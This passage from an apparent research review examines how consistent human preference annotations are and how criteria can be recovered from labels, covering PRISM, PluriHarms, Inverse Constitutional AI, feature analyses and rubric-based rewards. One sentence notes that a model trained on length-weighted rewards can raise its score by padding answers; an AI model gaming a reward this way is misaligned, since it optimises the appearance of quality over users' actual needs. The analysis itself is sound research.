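Only 44 of the inconsistent PRISM pairs had the same prompt, response and model. The two scores in each pair differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Those scores form three pairs, which may be among the 44.

For each case, the researchers noted the type of content, the quality of the response and the pattern of scores. They also judged whether reasonable criteria could conflict and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about such a response. They then assigned the case to one of four categories.

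| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | the reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | a response that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

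The same person could find the noncommittal answer balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. The score of 47 for a response that only repeated the prompt suggests that the person had not read the response properly.

The table does not show how often people rate the same response inconsistently, because the researchers selected these cases for their differing scores. They do not report how many exact repeats received similar scores. If there were 60 exact repeats in total, people would have been inconsistent most of the time, but if there were 1,000, the rate would have been about 4%.

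The categories also depend on the researchers' judgment. They call the scores for the greeting non-attitudes because they can't think of a preference that would explain them. But a participant might think the greeting is fine and give it 100 because nothing is wrong with it, or 50 because it is ordinary. She would then be unsure how to use the scale, although the score of 10 is harder to explain this way. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as support for their categories, but they assigned the categories partly by type of content. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently. Only four of the 44 cases were about contested values, the subject that most concerns them.

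Some of the repeated ratings may have been given at the same time. One person thanked a model for its "very helpful advice" and gave scores of 100 and 50 to the same reply, which mentioned tips on investing. After the first turn of a conversation, PRISM showed two responses from one model side by side, and in this case they were probably identical. It would be a strange coincidence if the person had typed the same sentence in two conversations and received the same reply. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the ratings as coming from different occasions, but if these two came from the same screen, they don't show that the person's judgment changed over time. Four of the nine cases the article describes include a score of exactly 50, which could also mean that the person never moved the slider.

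A person's ratings can change even when their preferences don't. Reward models usually learn from which of two responses to the same prompt a person rates higher. Suppose someone gives two responses 80 and 60 on Monday, then 55 and 35 on Thursday. Both scores have fallen by 25 points, but she still prefers the first response. If the scores were instead 52 and 50 on Monday, then 49 and 51 on Thursday, neither would have changed by more than 3 points, but her preference would have reversed.

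### Reworded prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the other three pairs of PluriHarms prompts equivalent, so they attribute large differences in ratings to the wording. Across the three pairs, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

| Subject of both prompts | People | Average ratings | Differ by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
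| Finding weaknesses in an app | 90 | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 91 | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

One person rated one of the reactor prompts 100 and the other 0. But the pairs may not all be equivalent. One of the app prompts says that the researcher will not exploit the weaknesses, while the other asks for detailed steps without that promise. In a pair about self-injury, Ghafouri and colleagues treat a stated wish to avoid the risks as making a prompt less harmful. By that standard, the two app prompts differ too. A single researcher made these judgments, and the article says that independent validation would strengthen confidence in them.

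PluriHarms also contains no exact repeats, so nobody knows how much the ratings would have varied with identical wording. The reactor pair is the best evidence that wording affected the ratings, because the average differed by 15 points. Ordinary wavering would have raised some people's ratings and lowered others', and these changes would mostly cancel out in the average. The researchers also tested two pairs of reworded prompts in a survey of only 15 people, and found a statistically significant difference for one pair.

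### Removing the less consistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms, removing the less consistent annotators changes the majority verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. To measure an annotator's consistency, they divide the variance of that person's ratings across different prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm, by the variance expected from the same number of that person's ratings picked at random. They interpret a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones.

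Suppose Maya and Tom rate five prompts about self-harm, ranging from a question about supporting a friend to a request for instructions. For each of them, five ratings picked at random would have an average variance of 1,250.

| Person | Ratings | Variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 80, 85, 90, 90, 95 | 26 | 0.02 |
| Tom | 5, 20, 50, 80, 100 | 1,264 | 1.01 |

Maya counts as far more consistent than Tom, but Tom may be distinguishing harmless requests from dangerous ones, and he might give exactly the same ratings if he saw the prompts again. Training a model on Maya's ratings alone could teach it to refuse the question about supporting a friend.

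This also affects how to interpret the article's finding that the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the other half did. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgments. But people like Maya, who consider everything on a theme dangerous, would produce the same pattern. Someone who gives every prompt about nuclear reactors 100 would pass even a true retest, but their ratings could still be wrong.

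The 18.6% figure seems to add two results together. The researchers simulated panels of five annotators and took each panel's majority verdict. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half gave a different verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. These add up to 28, or 18.7% of 150. Removing the less consistent half changed the verdict on only 17 prompts, or about 11%.

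Removing any half of the annotators would have changed some verdicts. If 52 of the 100 annotators consider a prompt harmful, most of a random half will consider it not harmful about a quarter of the time. PluriHarms has many borderline prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues do not report results for random halves.

### Four tests of consistency

These problems arise mostly because the datasets contain few true repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend four tests that developers of new datasets can build into the annotation task.

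| Test | Method | What inconsistent answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Time | repeat an item later | non-attitudes |
| Wording | ask the same thing in different words | constructed preferences |
| Order | swap the positions of the two responses | choosing with little thought |
| Related items | ask about several items that involve the same value | no coherent position, or unsettled views |

To check whether annotators answer consistently over time, the researchers suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds only $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is enough to identify most people who answer at random but not to rank the careful ones. With 20 repeats, someone who gives the same answer 80% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 65% to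 95%.

Someone who changes her answer over time may have no view, be torn between two good responses, or have learned something, as some participants in the kidney studies did.

None of the four tests can detect when annotators understand the criteria differently. Suppose one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. If a user writes that she has lost her job, the first will prefer a list of benefits she can claim, and the second will prefer a sympathetic reply. Each will make the same choice again next week, with the responses in the opposite order, and for other users in distress. Asking which response "assists the user effectively" won't change their choices, because each will understand the new phrase the same way they understood "helpful".

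Researchers can find such differences by interviewing annotators about what they think the criteria mean. They can also use differential item functioning, a statistical method for detecting when groups that agree on most items answer a particular one differently. If two groups give the same ratings for accuracy and tone but not for helpfulness, they may understand "helpful" differently. Developers can prevent some of this confusion by replacing a broad term with narrower ones, such as "accurate", "complete" and "clearly written".

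The problem seems to be common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the reasons annotators disagree into ten categories and traces most disagreements to causes such as unclear tasks or response style. If annotators disagree because a task is unclear, the developer should rewrite the task, since training a separate reward model for each annotator would only preserve the misunderstanding.

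### Other retests of judgments about AI responses

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) retested people more directly. Participants compared pairs of responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One response in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

| First answer | Same response preferred again |
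|---|---|
| One response much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| One response slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Total | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

These people were judging answers to their own questions, so they had more reason to care than most paid annotators, but they were less consistent than participants were in the hard kidney cases. This may be partly because they could also call the responses "about the same", which counted as a change. The gap between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could be chance. The researchers nevertheless tested their reward model only on strong preferences. It predicted 72.8% of them, close to the rate at which people repeated their own.

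People can also contradict themselves within minutes. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the PRISM participants back two years later for *PRISM-X*. After talking to four models, participants ranked them and rated them from 0 to 100. The highest-rated model was also ranked first 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. This resembles the gap between choices and prices that Lichtenstein and Slovic found, although here it may just be noise. A developer who collects ratings would therefore often record a different favourite from one who collects rankings.

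The same participants' written preferences seemed much more stable. Kirk and colleagues showed participants the instructions for AI behaviour they had each written in 2023, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences, although 47% chose to edit them. This is an easier test than a repeated choice because people saw their old answer before responding, and in the choice blindness experiments many people endorsed answers they had never given.

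Rewording the instructions seems to have a modest effect on experienced annotators. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a study in which paraphrasing the guidelines reduced kappa between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72, even though the annotators had confirmed that the task was the same. The paper also reports its own test with ten professional annotators, which found human robustness to rewording of 0.80.

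People can be very consistent when the question is narrow. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. They later rated some pairs again with the responses in the opposite order, and every new rating was within one point of the original. Random ratings would be that close only 52% of the time. But the annotators were judging similarity rather than stating a preference, and a one-point change could still reverse a close comparison.

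### Whether the noise averages out

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that labeling errors cancel out across many annotators only if the errors are random. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators have a stable preference, with 42 preferring response A and 28 preferring response B. If the other 30 have no preference and choose at random, A wins by about 57 to 43. But if all 30 choose B because it is longer, B wins by 58 to 42, and collecting more labels of the same kind would make the wrong result look more certain.

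Both kinds of error appear in the reworded PluriHarms prompts. Many individuals rated the two app prompts very differently, but the averages were almost the same, so these differences largely canceled out. The average ratings of the reactor prompts still differed by 15 points.

Another objection is that statistical models can correct for systematic errors, for example by estimating how reliable each annotator is. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist, but argue that different kinds of inconsistency need different remedies. They say a developer should discard non-attitudes, rewrite confusing questions, and keep constructed preferences while noting what prompted them. A developer can't distinguish these cases using a single estimate of reliability. This is a good argument for collecting repeated and reworded items, although Ghafouri and colleagues' attempt to sort 44 cases shows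 that the categories are hard to tell apart even with repeats.

Ghafouri and colleagues also reject inattention as the explanation, because inconsistencies persisted among annotators who had passed attention checks. But someone can pass a few checks and lose concentration later, and the researchers themselves attribute some of the 44 cases to careless reading.

Researchers do not yet know how much these errors affect trained models. Ghafouri and colleagues say they have not tested whether removing inconsistent annotators, or giving them less weight, produces a better reward model. In PRISM-X, every extra 100 characters in a model's first response multiplied the odds that a participant would choose it by 1.57, and the models that Kirk and colleagues had trained on PRISM's ratings wrote longer responses than the original model. If participants valued the extra detail, the training worked, but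 they may instead have used length as a shortcut when they had no view. In that case, the models learned the shortcut, and averaging over more participants would not have prevented it.

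## Annotators' stated criteria and the criteria inferred from their labels

The PRISM-X results don't explain why participants tended to choose longer responses. Developers who want to know what annotators care about can ask them or look for features of the responses that predict their labels. They can compare the two approaches using PRISM's data, because participants said which qualities of an AI response mattered to them before they rated any.

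Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate the importance of each of seven qualities on a slider from 0 to 100. After each conversation, participants also rated how much each quality had mattered in choosing their favourite opening response. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) report the averages in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*.

| Quality | Importance stated beforehand | Importance as a reason for a choice |
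|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | 82.6 |
| Factual and informative | 88.7 | 79.4 |
| Well written and coherent | 86.8 | 82.6 |
| Safe | 80.5 | 72.1 |
| Covers several viewpoints | 76.0 | 66.0 |
| Creative and inspiring | 69.8 | 62.1 |
| Reflects my values | 54.2 | 67.0 |

The qualities rank in a similar order in both columns, except for values, which people could mark as not applicable when they gave their reasons. But Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between individual participants' survey answers and their later reasons. Weak correlations are partly to be expected, because almost everyone gave the top three qualities high scores, leaving little variation between people. Both columns are self-reports, so even a strong correlation would not show that these qualities explain the ratings.

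### Stated priorities and actual ratings

Chen and colleagues compared the survey answers with 29,347 ratings by 1,396 participants. They analysed differences between responses to the same prompt, controlling for the model that wrote each response and its position on the screen. Of the twelve text features they measured, seven were proxies for the surveyed qualities. For example, they used the number of numerals and capitalised words as a proxy for factual content. The survey had not asked about the other five, which included length. The table shows the change in rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in some of these features.

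| Feature | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Warnings and caveats | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

Length had the strongest association, although Kirk and colleagues had instructed the models to write at most 50 words so that length would not distort the ratings.

Participants who gave a quality higher priority did not reliably give more weight to the matching text feature. The weight rose by an average of 0.09 rating points for each standard deviation of priority, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.25. This may not reflect the poor self-knowledge that Nisbett and Wilson described, because most of the text features were bad measures of the qualities. For example, a response full of names and numbers is not necessarily factual, and participants hardly perceived such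 responses as more factual, though they did perceive longer responses that way.

Chen and colleagues therefore also measured each model's reputation, meaning how other participants had rated its performance on each quality. Participants who prioritised facts tended to give higher ratings to responses from models that other people found especially factual. The weight now rose by 0.93 points for each standard deviation of priority. When the researchers paired each priority with the models' reputation for a different quality, the average fell to −0.06. So the stated priorities did predict the ratings to some extent, but the effect is small compared with the typical 52-point gap between the best and worst responses in a conversation.

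Like Cash and Oppenheimer's study of schools, these tests compare people with one another, so weak results do not show that people misjudge their own order of priorities.

Participants' written comments were a better guide to how much weight they gave length in their ratings than the relative priorities from the survey, which did not detectably predict it. People who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight. The estimate implies that someone who did so in all their other conversations would give length about 6 points less weight than someone who never mentioned it, which is enough to cancel the average preference for longer answers. The link was weaker but still clear when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. Developers who want to know how long to make answers should therefore ask people about length rather than helpfulness.

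This finding needs confirmation because Chen and colleagues had not planned the analysis in advance and their program detected only about a fifth of the requests about length. These requests also had no detectable link to the ratings in the same conversation, which is odd if both express the same preference.

Participants' stated priorities and written comments did little to improve predictions of their individual choices. A model fitted to everyone's ratings put 65.8% of new pairs in the right order. Adding a participant's stated priorities brought no detectable improvement, and adding their written comments raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. A better general model, with no personal information, raised it by 1.11 points.

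People do want different things. Chen and colleagues estimate that the weight people give to longer answers averages 0.23 on a standardised scale, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, other things being equal. But participants had a median of only six conversations, too few to tell who those people are. When the researchers estimated each person's feature weights twice, from different halves of the conversations, the two estimates were almost unrelated (an average correlation of 0.02). Morris and colleagues collected 100 choices from each person to avoid this problem.

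Collecting more choices does not necessarily make stated preferences more useful. In *LiteraryTaste*, a study cited by Chen and colleagues, 60 readers described their reading preferences and each made 100 choices between two creative texts. The descriptions were of limited use for modelling the choices.

### When length and accuracy go together

Annotators may prefer longer answers for their length itself, or because longer answers tend to contain more correct information. Researchers can't tell these motives apart from the labels alone if the two features always occur together. Suppose an annotator compares 100 pairs in which one response is both longer and more accurate, and she picks that response 88 times. In a Bradley–Terry model, the fitted weights on accuracy and length add up to about 2, but any split of that total between them fits her labels equally well.

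| Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Chooses long and accurate over short and inaccurate | Chooses short and accurate over long and inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

All three models fit her labels equally well, and another thousand pairs of the same kind would not help to choose between them. The choice matters because a language model trained with the last one can raise its score by padding its answers.

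A developer could settle this by asking her, "If two answers were equally accurate, would you prefer the longer one?" If she says no, the first row is correct. The developer could also show her pairs in which the shorter answer is the accurate one, but ordinary data may contain few of them. If there were 10 such pairs among 200 and she picked the accurate answer in 9, the 95% interval for her true rate of doing so would run from about 56% to nearly 100%. At the lower end, the weights would be 1.1 for accuracy and 0.9 for length, so length could still matter almost as much as accuracy.

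*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* applies this idea to a game about foraging for mushrooms. Users compare mushrooms and also say which features mattered. If a user says she chose a mushroom for its colour and shape, the program can infer that she probably does not care about its weight.

An annotator can report her criteria only as accurately as she knows them. She may sincerely want accurate answers but be unable to check the facts, and so treat length as a sign of accuracy. She would then say that length doesn't matter and still pick long, inaccurate answers. Her statement would correctly describe what she wants, even though the weights fitted to her labels would correctly show that she rewards length. A developer who wants accurate answers should follow the statement.

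### Inverse Constitutional AI

Researchers can also recover criteria from labels without choosing the features in advance. In constitutional AI, a language model judges responses by a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work backwards from the judgments to the principles. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model reads each pair of responses with its label and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
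2. A program groups principles that have similar meanings.
3. It picks one principle at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and says which response the principle favours or that it is not relevant.
5. The program discards principles that don't help to predict the labels or that apply to less than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of labels they predict correctly minus the number they get wrong, and keeps the top few.

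To test the result, the researchers give the finished constitution to a language model and measure how often its judgments match the labels.

They first tried this on 30 invented pairs whose labels followed three arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs. The constitutions often closely matched the true rules. They then used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, each labelled by four people. GPT-4o agreed with people's labels about as often with a constitution as when told to pick the better response, so this result is little help in judging whether the principles are right. The researchers therefore flipped every label. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the flipped labels. A constitution derived from 65 flipped pairs raised this to 66% on new pairs, so the method can extract principles that a model would not otherwise apply.

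Findeis and colleagues also looked for principles that annotators might disown. They had GPT-4o-mini generate 400 candidates, selected some that suggested a bias, and tested them on larger datasets, including PRISM and data from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), a website where visitors compare answers from different models.

| Principle: select the response that... | Chatbot Arena: applies to | Labels matched | PRISM: applies to | Labels matched |
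|---|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 97.1% | 57.1% | 96.9% | 57.7% |
| provides a numbered list | 45.5% | 62.3% | 17.7% | 71.6% |
| emphasises neutrality over information | 10.2% | 40.8% | 46.2% | 58.0% |
| is overly general and vague | 9.6% | 26.8% | 23.1% | 26.1% |

In PRISM, the principle about length is right only slightly more than half the time, but it applies to almost every pair. For every 100 pairs, it gets about 15 more right than wrong, compared with about 8 for the principle about numbered lists, so the method would rank the length principle higher.

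The phrase "overly lengthy" is misleading, though, because the models had instructions to stay within 50 words, so few PRISM pairs can have contained such a response. GPT-4o-mini must usually have picked whichever response was longer. The result shows that annotators tended to prefer longer responses, not that they liked padding.

The researchers also wrote constitutions for small groups and individuals. PRISM participants from one region had given unusually high ratings to the model Mistral-7b, and the constitutions suggested that they liked its concise answers. But this analysis used only 30 pairs and tested the principles on the same pairs that had produced them. The personal constitutions for two Chatbot Arena users used only 9 and 12 labels and were also tested on the data that had produced them. Findeis and colleagues warn that several constitutions may explain the same labels equally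 well, and that a good fit does not show that annotators used the principles.

### What's In My Human Feedback?

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) starts from the differences between paired responses instead of guesses about why someone chose one. A program converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding in each pair from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns 32 features and uses about four of them to approximately rebuild each difference.

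At this stage, the features are numbers without descriptions. A language model reads five pairs of responses in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses, for example "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results match its numbers significantly better than chance. They then estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of being chosen when length stays the same.

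Because the first two stages don't use the labels, they show which preferences a dataset could reveal. If both responses in every pair are formal, the labels can't show whether annotators like informality. Responses in PRISM differ mainly in style, tone and whether they refuse to engage. Responses differ more in content in Community Alignment, a dataset whose creators told a model to produce answers with diverse values.

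Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. They measured accuracy by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a model that perfectly separates pairs won by the first response from pairs won by the second. The features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model, so they captured about two thirds of its improvement over guessing. The share was 93% for LMArena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, the dataset that Wu used. These are some of the most telling features:

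| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Community Alignment | uses paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Community Alignment | emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |
| PRISM | won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
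| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The two PRISM features help interpret the neutrality principle that Findeis and colleagues found. Participants liked neutral discussion of a controversial topic but disliked a refusal to take any position. A principle that rewards "neutrality over information" does not distinguish between these, so the conclusion depends on how a language model words the feature.

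Developers would reject the preference against refusals found in the LMArena data, though the annotators might not. Movva and colleagues found that the refusals were usually correct responses to toxic requests. The annotators had often asked for the unsafe content themselves, so their labels may accurately record what they wanted. When the researchers reversed 1,000 of these labels and trained a reward model on the corrected data, its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Its performance on other tests did not fall significantly.

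Annotators also differ over formatting. Most people in Community Alignment preferred lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Adjusting this single feature for each person improved predictions of their later choices. With few labels per person, pairs that differed strongly in formatting helped more than random pairs. A developer who can ask each person only a few questions should therefore choose questions that test a particular preference.

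Movva and colleagues compared their method with an older one, Inverse Constitutional AI, by taking the ten strongest features from each method on each of five datasets. After controlling for length, 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. The older method missed the preferences against refusals and for formatting on LMArena. But each method found some predictive features that the other did not, so a developer could use both.

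### Explanations and instructions

Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and the analysis had not used these explanations. Movva and colleagues had a language model check whether each of 5,000 explanations mentioned any of the four features that most distinguished the two responses being compared. The model found a match for 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% when four of the other features were chosen at random.

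Annotators therefore often mention real differences between the responses. The test does not show that these differences decided their choices, because it used the strongest features in each pair whether or not they predicted the label. Wu's experiment with swapped responses showed that people can point to real features of a response they had rejected. Still, some annotators openly gave reasons that a developer might consider superficial, such as formatting, which is not necessarily a hidden bias if people say they want it. One chose a response because "the list format helps me better read" the route it described.

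Comparing recovered criteria with the annotators' instructions is harder, because some developers gave few instructions. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. OpenAI selected annotators partly by how well they agreed with its researchers, so criteria inferred from their labels may partly be the researchers' own.

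OpenAI has also compared people's rankings with those of a model that applied its Model Spec, the document describing how its models should behave. The two agreed about 80% of the time and disagreed mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. This agreement does not show that people had the Model Spec's principles in mind, since a model may agree with people mainly because of its earlier training. GPT-4o, for example, matched the AlpacaEval labels equally well with and without a constitution.

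In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that people can state useful criteria. They crowdsourced explicit criteria for contested prompts and found that scores based on these criteria predicted rankings they had not used to produce the scores.

Some criteria may be impossible to put into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) introduces a dataset of 317 million judgments for studying such tacit preferences in creative fields, where experts decide what is good. It gives the example of academics, who learn what their field values partly by seeing which papers get accepted. Tacit criteria could explain some of the gap between Movva and colleagues' features and a full reward model. But the features also ignore the prompt, so they can't capture whether a response suits the request.

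### Conditional criteria

None of the studies cited here tested whether annotators' labels match their stated criteria when those criteria depend on context. PRISM contains some of the data needed to test this, because participants wrote instructions for how an AI should behave and could include how it should adapt to contexts such as professional help and storytelling. Chen and colleagues used what participants wrote only to measure how closely each response resembled it, but a response can follow a rule such as "keep factual answers short" without resembling its wording.

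The ratings depended on context. The average weight on length rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation increase in prompt length, and was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics. Participants also penalised refusals less in those conversations. But these are averages over many people, so they don't show which participants would have stated a conditional rule or followed it.

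The methods for recovering criteria also have trouble with criteria that apply only to some prompts. Inverse Constitutional AI can in principle propose a rule such as "for requests to be taught something, select the longer response", but by default it discards the rule if such requests make up less than 10% of the data, even if annotators follow it every time. In Movva and colleagues' method, each feature has the same effect whatever the prompt. When the researchers let a model use combinations of prompt and response, its average AUC rose only from 0.717 to 0.726, but on HH-RLHF it rose from 0.647 to 0.674. They leave prompt-dependent weights to future work.

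Hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain the sustainability result, because three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The researchers read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. An annotator could have explained in one sentence that responses should mention the environment only when it bears on the question. A reward model that learns the average effect instead may give environmental advice a lower score even when a user has asked for it.

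## Prompts, principles and rubrics as training signals

A developer can write down a rule like the one about environmental advice and have a language model grade responses by it, instead of leaving a reward model to infer the rule. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes human comparisons and rubrics as the two main kinds of feedback for training language models on tasks without checkable answers.

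### Who writes the criteria

Developers also use written principles, which are broader than rubrics. The principles in OpenAI's Model Spec apply to any request, whereas a rubric often covers a single prompt. In constitutional AI, a language model uses such principles to make some of the judgments that humans would otherwise make in training.

Rubrics can come from people or from models. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) found that training models on rubrics people had written for each prompt worked better, often significantly, than training on rubrics written by OpenAI's o3-mini. But writing a rubric for every prompt takes a lot of work, so *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model write each one from a reference answer, which stands in for an expert's guidance. These rubrics worked better than a fixed list of generic criteria, which missed what particular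 prompts required. *OpenRubrics*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues, uses models to produce rubrics on a large scale.

Developers still use human comparisons in these methods to find or check criteria. For example, the developers of Tencent's Yuanbao Search have several language models draft criteria for judging sets of search results. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) compares the resulting grades with human verdicts on 2,000 pairs.

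In all of these methods, someone other than the user writes the criteria. A doctor's rubric for a medical question records what the doctor thinks a good answer contains, and the patient may want something else. *PrefDisco* (2025), a benchmark for personalised responses, instead adapts the rubric to each user's stated preferences. If a user wants simple terminology, the grader gives the most points to responses that use it.

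### Descriptions, examples and interviews

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested three ways for people to tell a language model what they want: describing it, labeling examples, or answering the model's questions. GPT-4 made the predictions for all three, whereas the study of YouTube comment filters used different models for descriptions and labels.

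Each of the 388 participants spent up to five minutes on one method and one subject. The subjects were which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. The model asked one of three kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Example (paraphrased) |
|---|---|
| A particular case | Is it ethical to steal bread from a large company to feed your family? |
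| Yes or no | Is it ethical to steal bread for a starving child? |
| Open-ended | How does extreme hunger affect the ethics of stealing bread? |

Participants then answered new test questions, and GPT-4 estimated the probability that they would say yes to each. If it estimated 80%, it scored 0.8 if the participant said yes and 0.2 if they said no. Because people often gave the same answers, the researchers measured how much each method improved this score compared with when GPT-4 had no information about the participant. On average, participants' answers varied about as much as if 77% of them had agreed on every question.

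Answering questions led to better predictions than writing a description in 6 of 10 comparisons, and in 7 of 10 when the measure also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions beat descriptions on all three subjects, though the study was too small to establish the difference for the loaf of bread. The researchers tested labelling examples only for articles, where the model's questions, especially the open-ended ones, did significantly better. Participants generally found yes-or-no questions and labelling less mentally demanding than writing a description.

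For email addresses, written descriptions made the predictions slightly worse than no information. This could be chance, but some participants also wrote rules they did not follow. One wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. This participant may not have thought of universities when writing the rule.

A question about a particular case can bring such exceptions to mind. One participant, when asked about stealing bread from a large company, had no problem with stealing it to feed a family but objected to stealing it to get back at the company. A short description of the participant's preferences could easily leave out this condition.

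Participants who answered the questions gave similar test answers to those who wrote descriptions, so the questions did not seem to change what people wanted. But the experiment does not show that statements are generally more informative than choices, because deciding whether a website should accept a particular address is much like labelling an example, even if a language model invented the address.

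Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) later ran a test with simulated users in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. They wrote five user profiles with GPT-4 Turbo and had it choose between responses as each user would. They then gave a reward model either the original profile or one that GPT-4 Turbo had inferred from some of the user's choices.

| Information about the user | Choices predicted |
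|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
| Profile inferred from 2 choices | 63.7% |
| Profile inferred from 8 choices | 69.6% |
| Profile inferred from 32 choices | 76.2% |
| The original profile | 80.3% |

A good description was therefore more useful than 32 choices. But the simulated users were supposed to follow their profiles, so the test assumes their self-descriptions are accurate. A real user might describe herself less accurately, like the participant who forgot about .edu addresses.

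### How a rubric becomes a reward

To train with a rubric, a developer has the language model answer a prompt, often several times. A second model, the grader, checks each answer against the criteria and adds up the points. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely, as in RLHF.

In an invented example, a rubric has three criteria, one of which applies only to medical questions. A language model gives either brief or detailed answers, all of them correct. The brief answers are under 100 words, while the detailed ones are longer and, for medical questions, explain when to see a doctor. One user asks how to remove limescale from a kettle, and another asks what to take for a headache.

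| Criterion | Points | Brief answer | Detailed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question correctly | 5 | yes | yes |
| Uses no more than 100 words | 3 | yes | no |
| If the question is medical, explains when to see a doctor | 4 | no | only if medical |
| **Grade for the kettle question** | | 8/8 = 100% | 5/8 = 63% |
| **Grade for the headache question** | | 8/12 = 67% | 9/12 = 75% |

Each grade is the points earned divided by the points available for that prompt. Training on these grades would make the model more likely to answer questions like the first briefly and questions like the second in detail.

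The grader has to apply the condition correctly. If it applied the third criterion to every prompt, the brief answer about the kettle would get 8 points out of 12 and a long answer that also explained when to see a doctor would get 9. Training would then encourage adding medical advice to answers about kettles. The grader also has to decide which questions are medical. Someone who asks whether she can shower in contact lenses may just want a yes or no, but the answer affects her health.

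### Conditions in a reward model

A reward model also receives the prompt, so it can learn the same rule without a rubric if the training data include the relevant cases. If annotators compared only answers to household questions, their labels would not show that they want a different kind of answer about headaches.

To test whether preference models take account of such conditions, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset in which the better response depends entirely on added context. One prompt is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, and the other economics. The first is better if the criterion is nutritional facts, and the second if it is the effect on the food industry. The context can be a criterion like these or a scenario, such as a student preparing for a business competition.

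| | No context | Criterion given | Scenario given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
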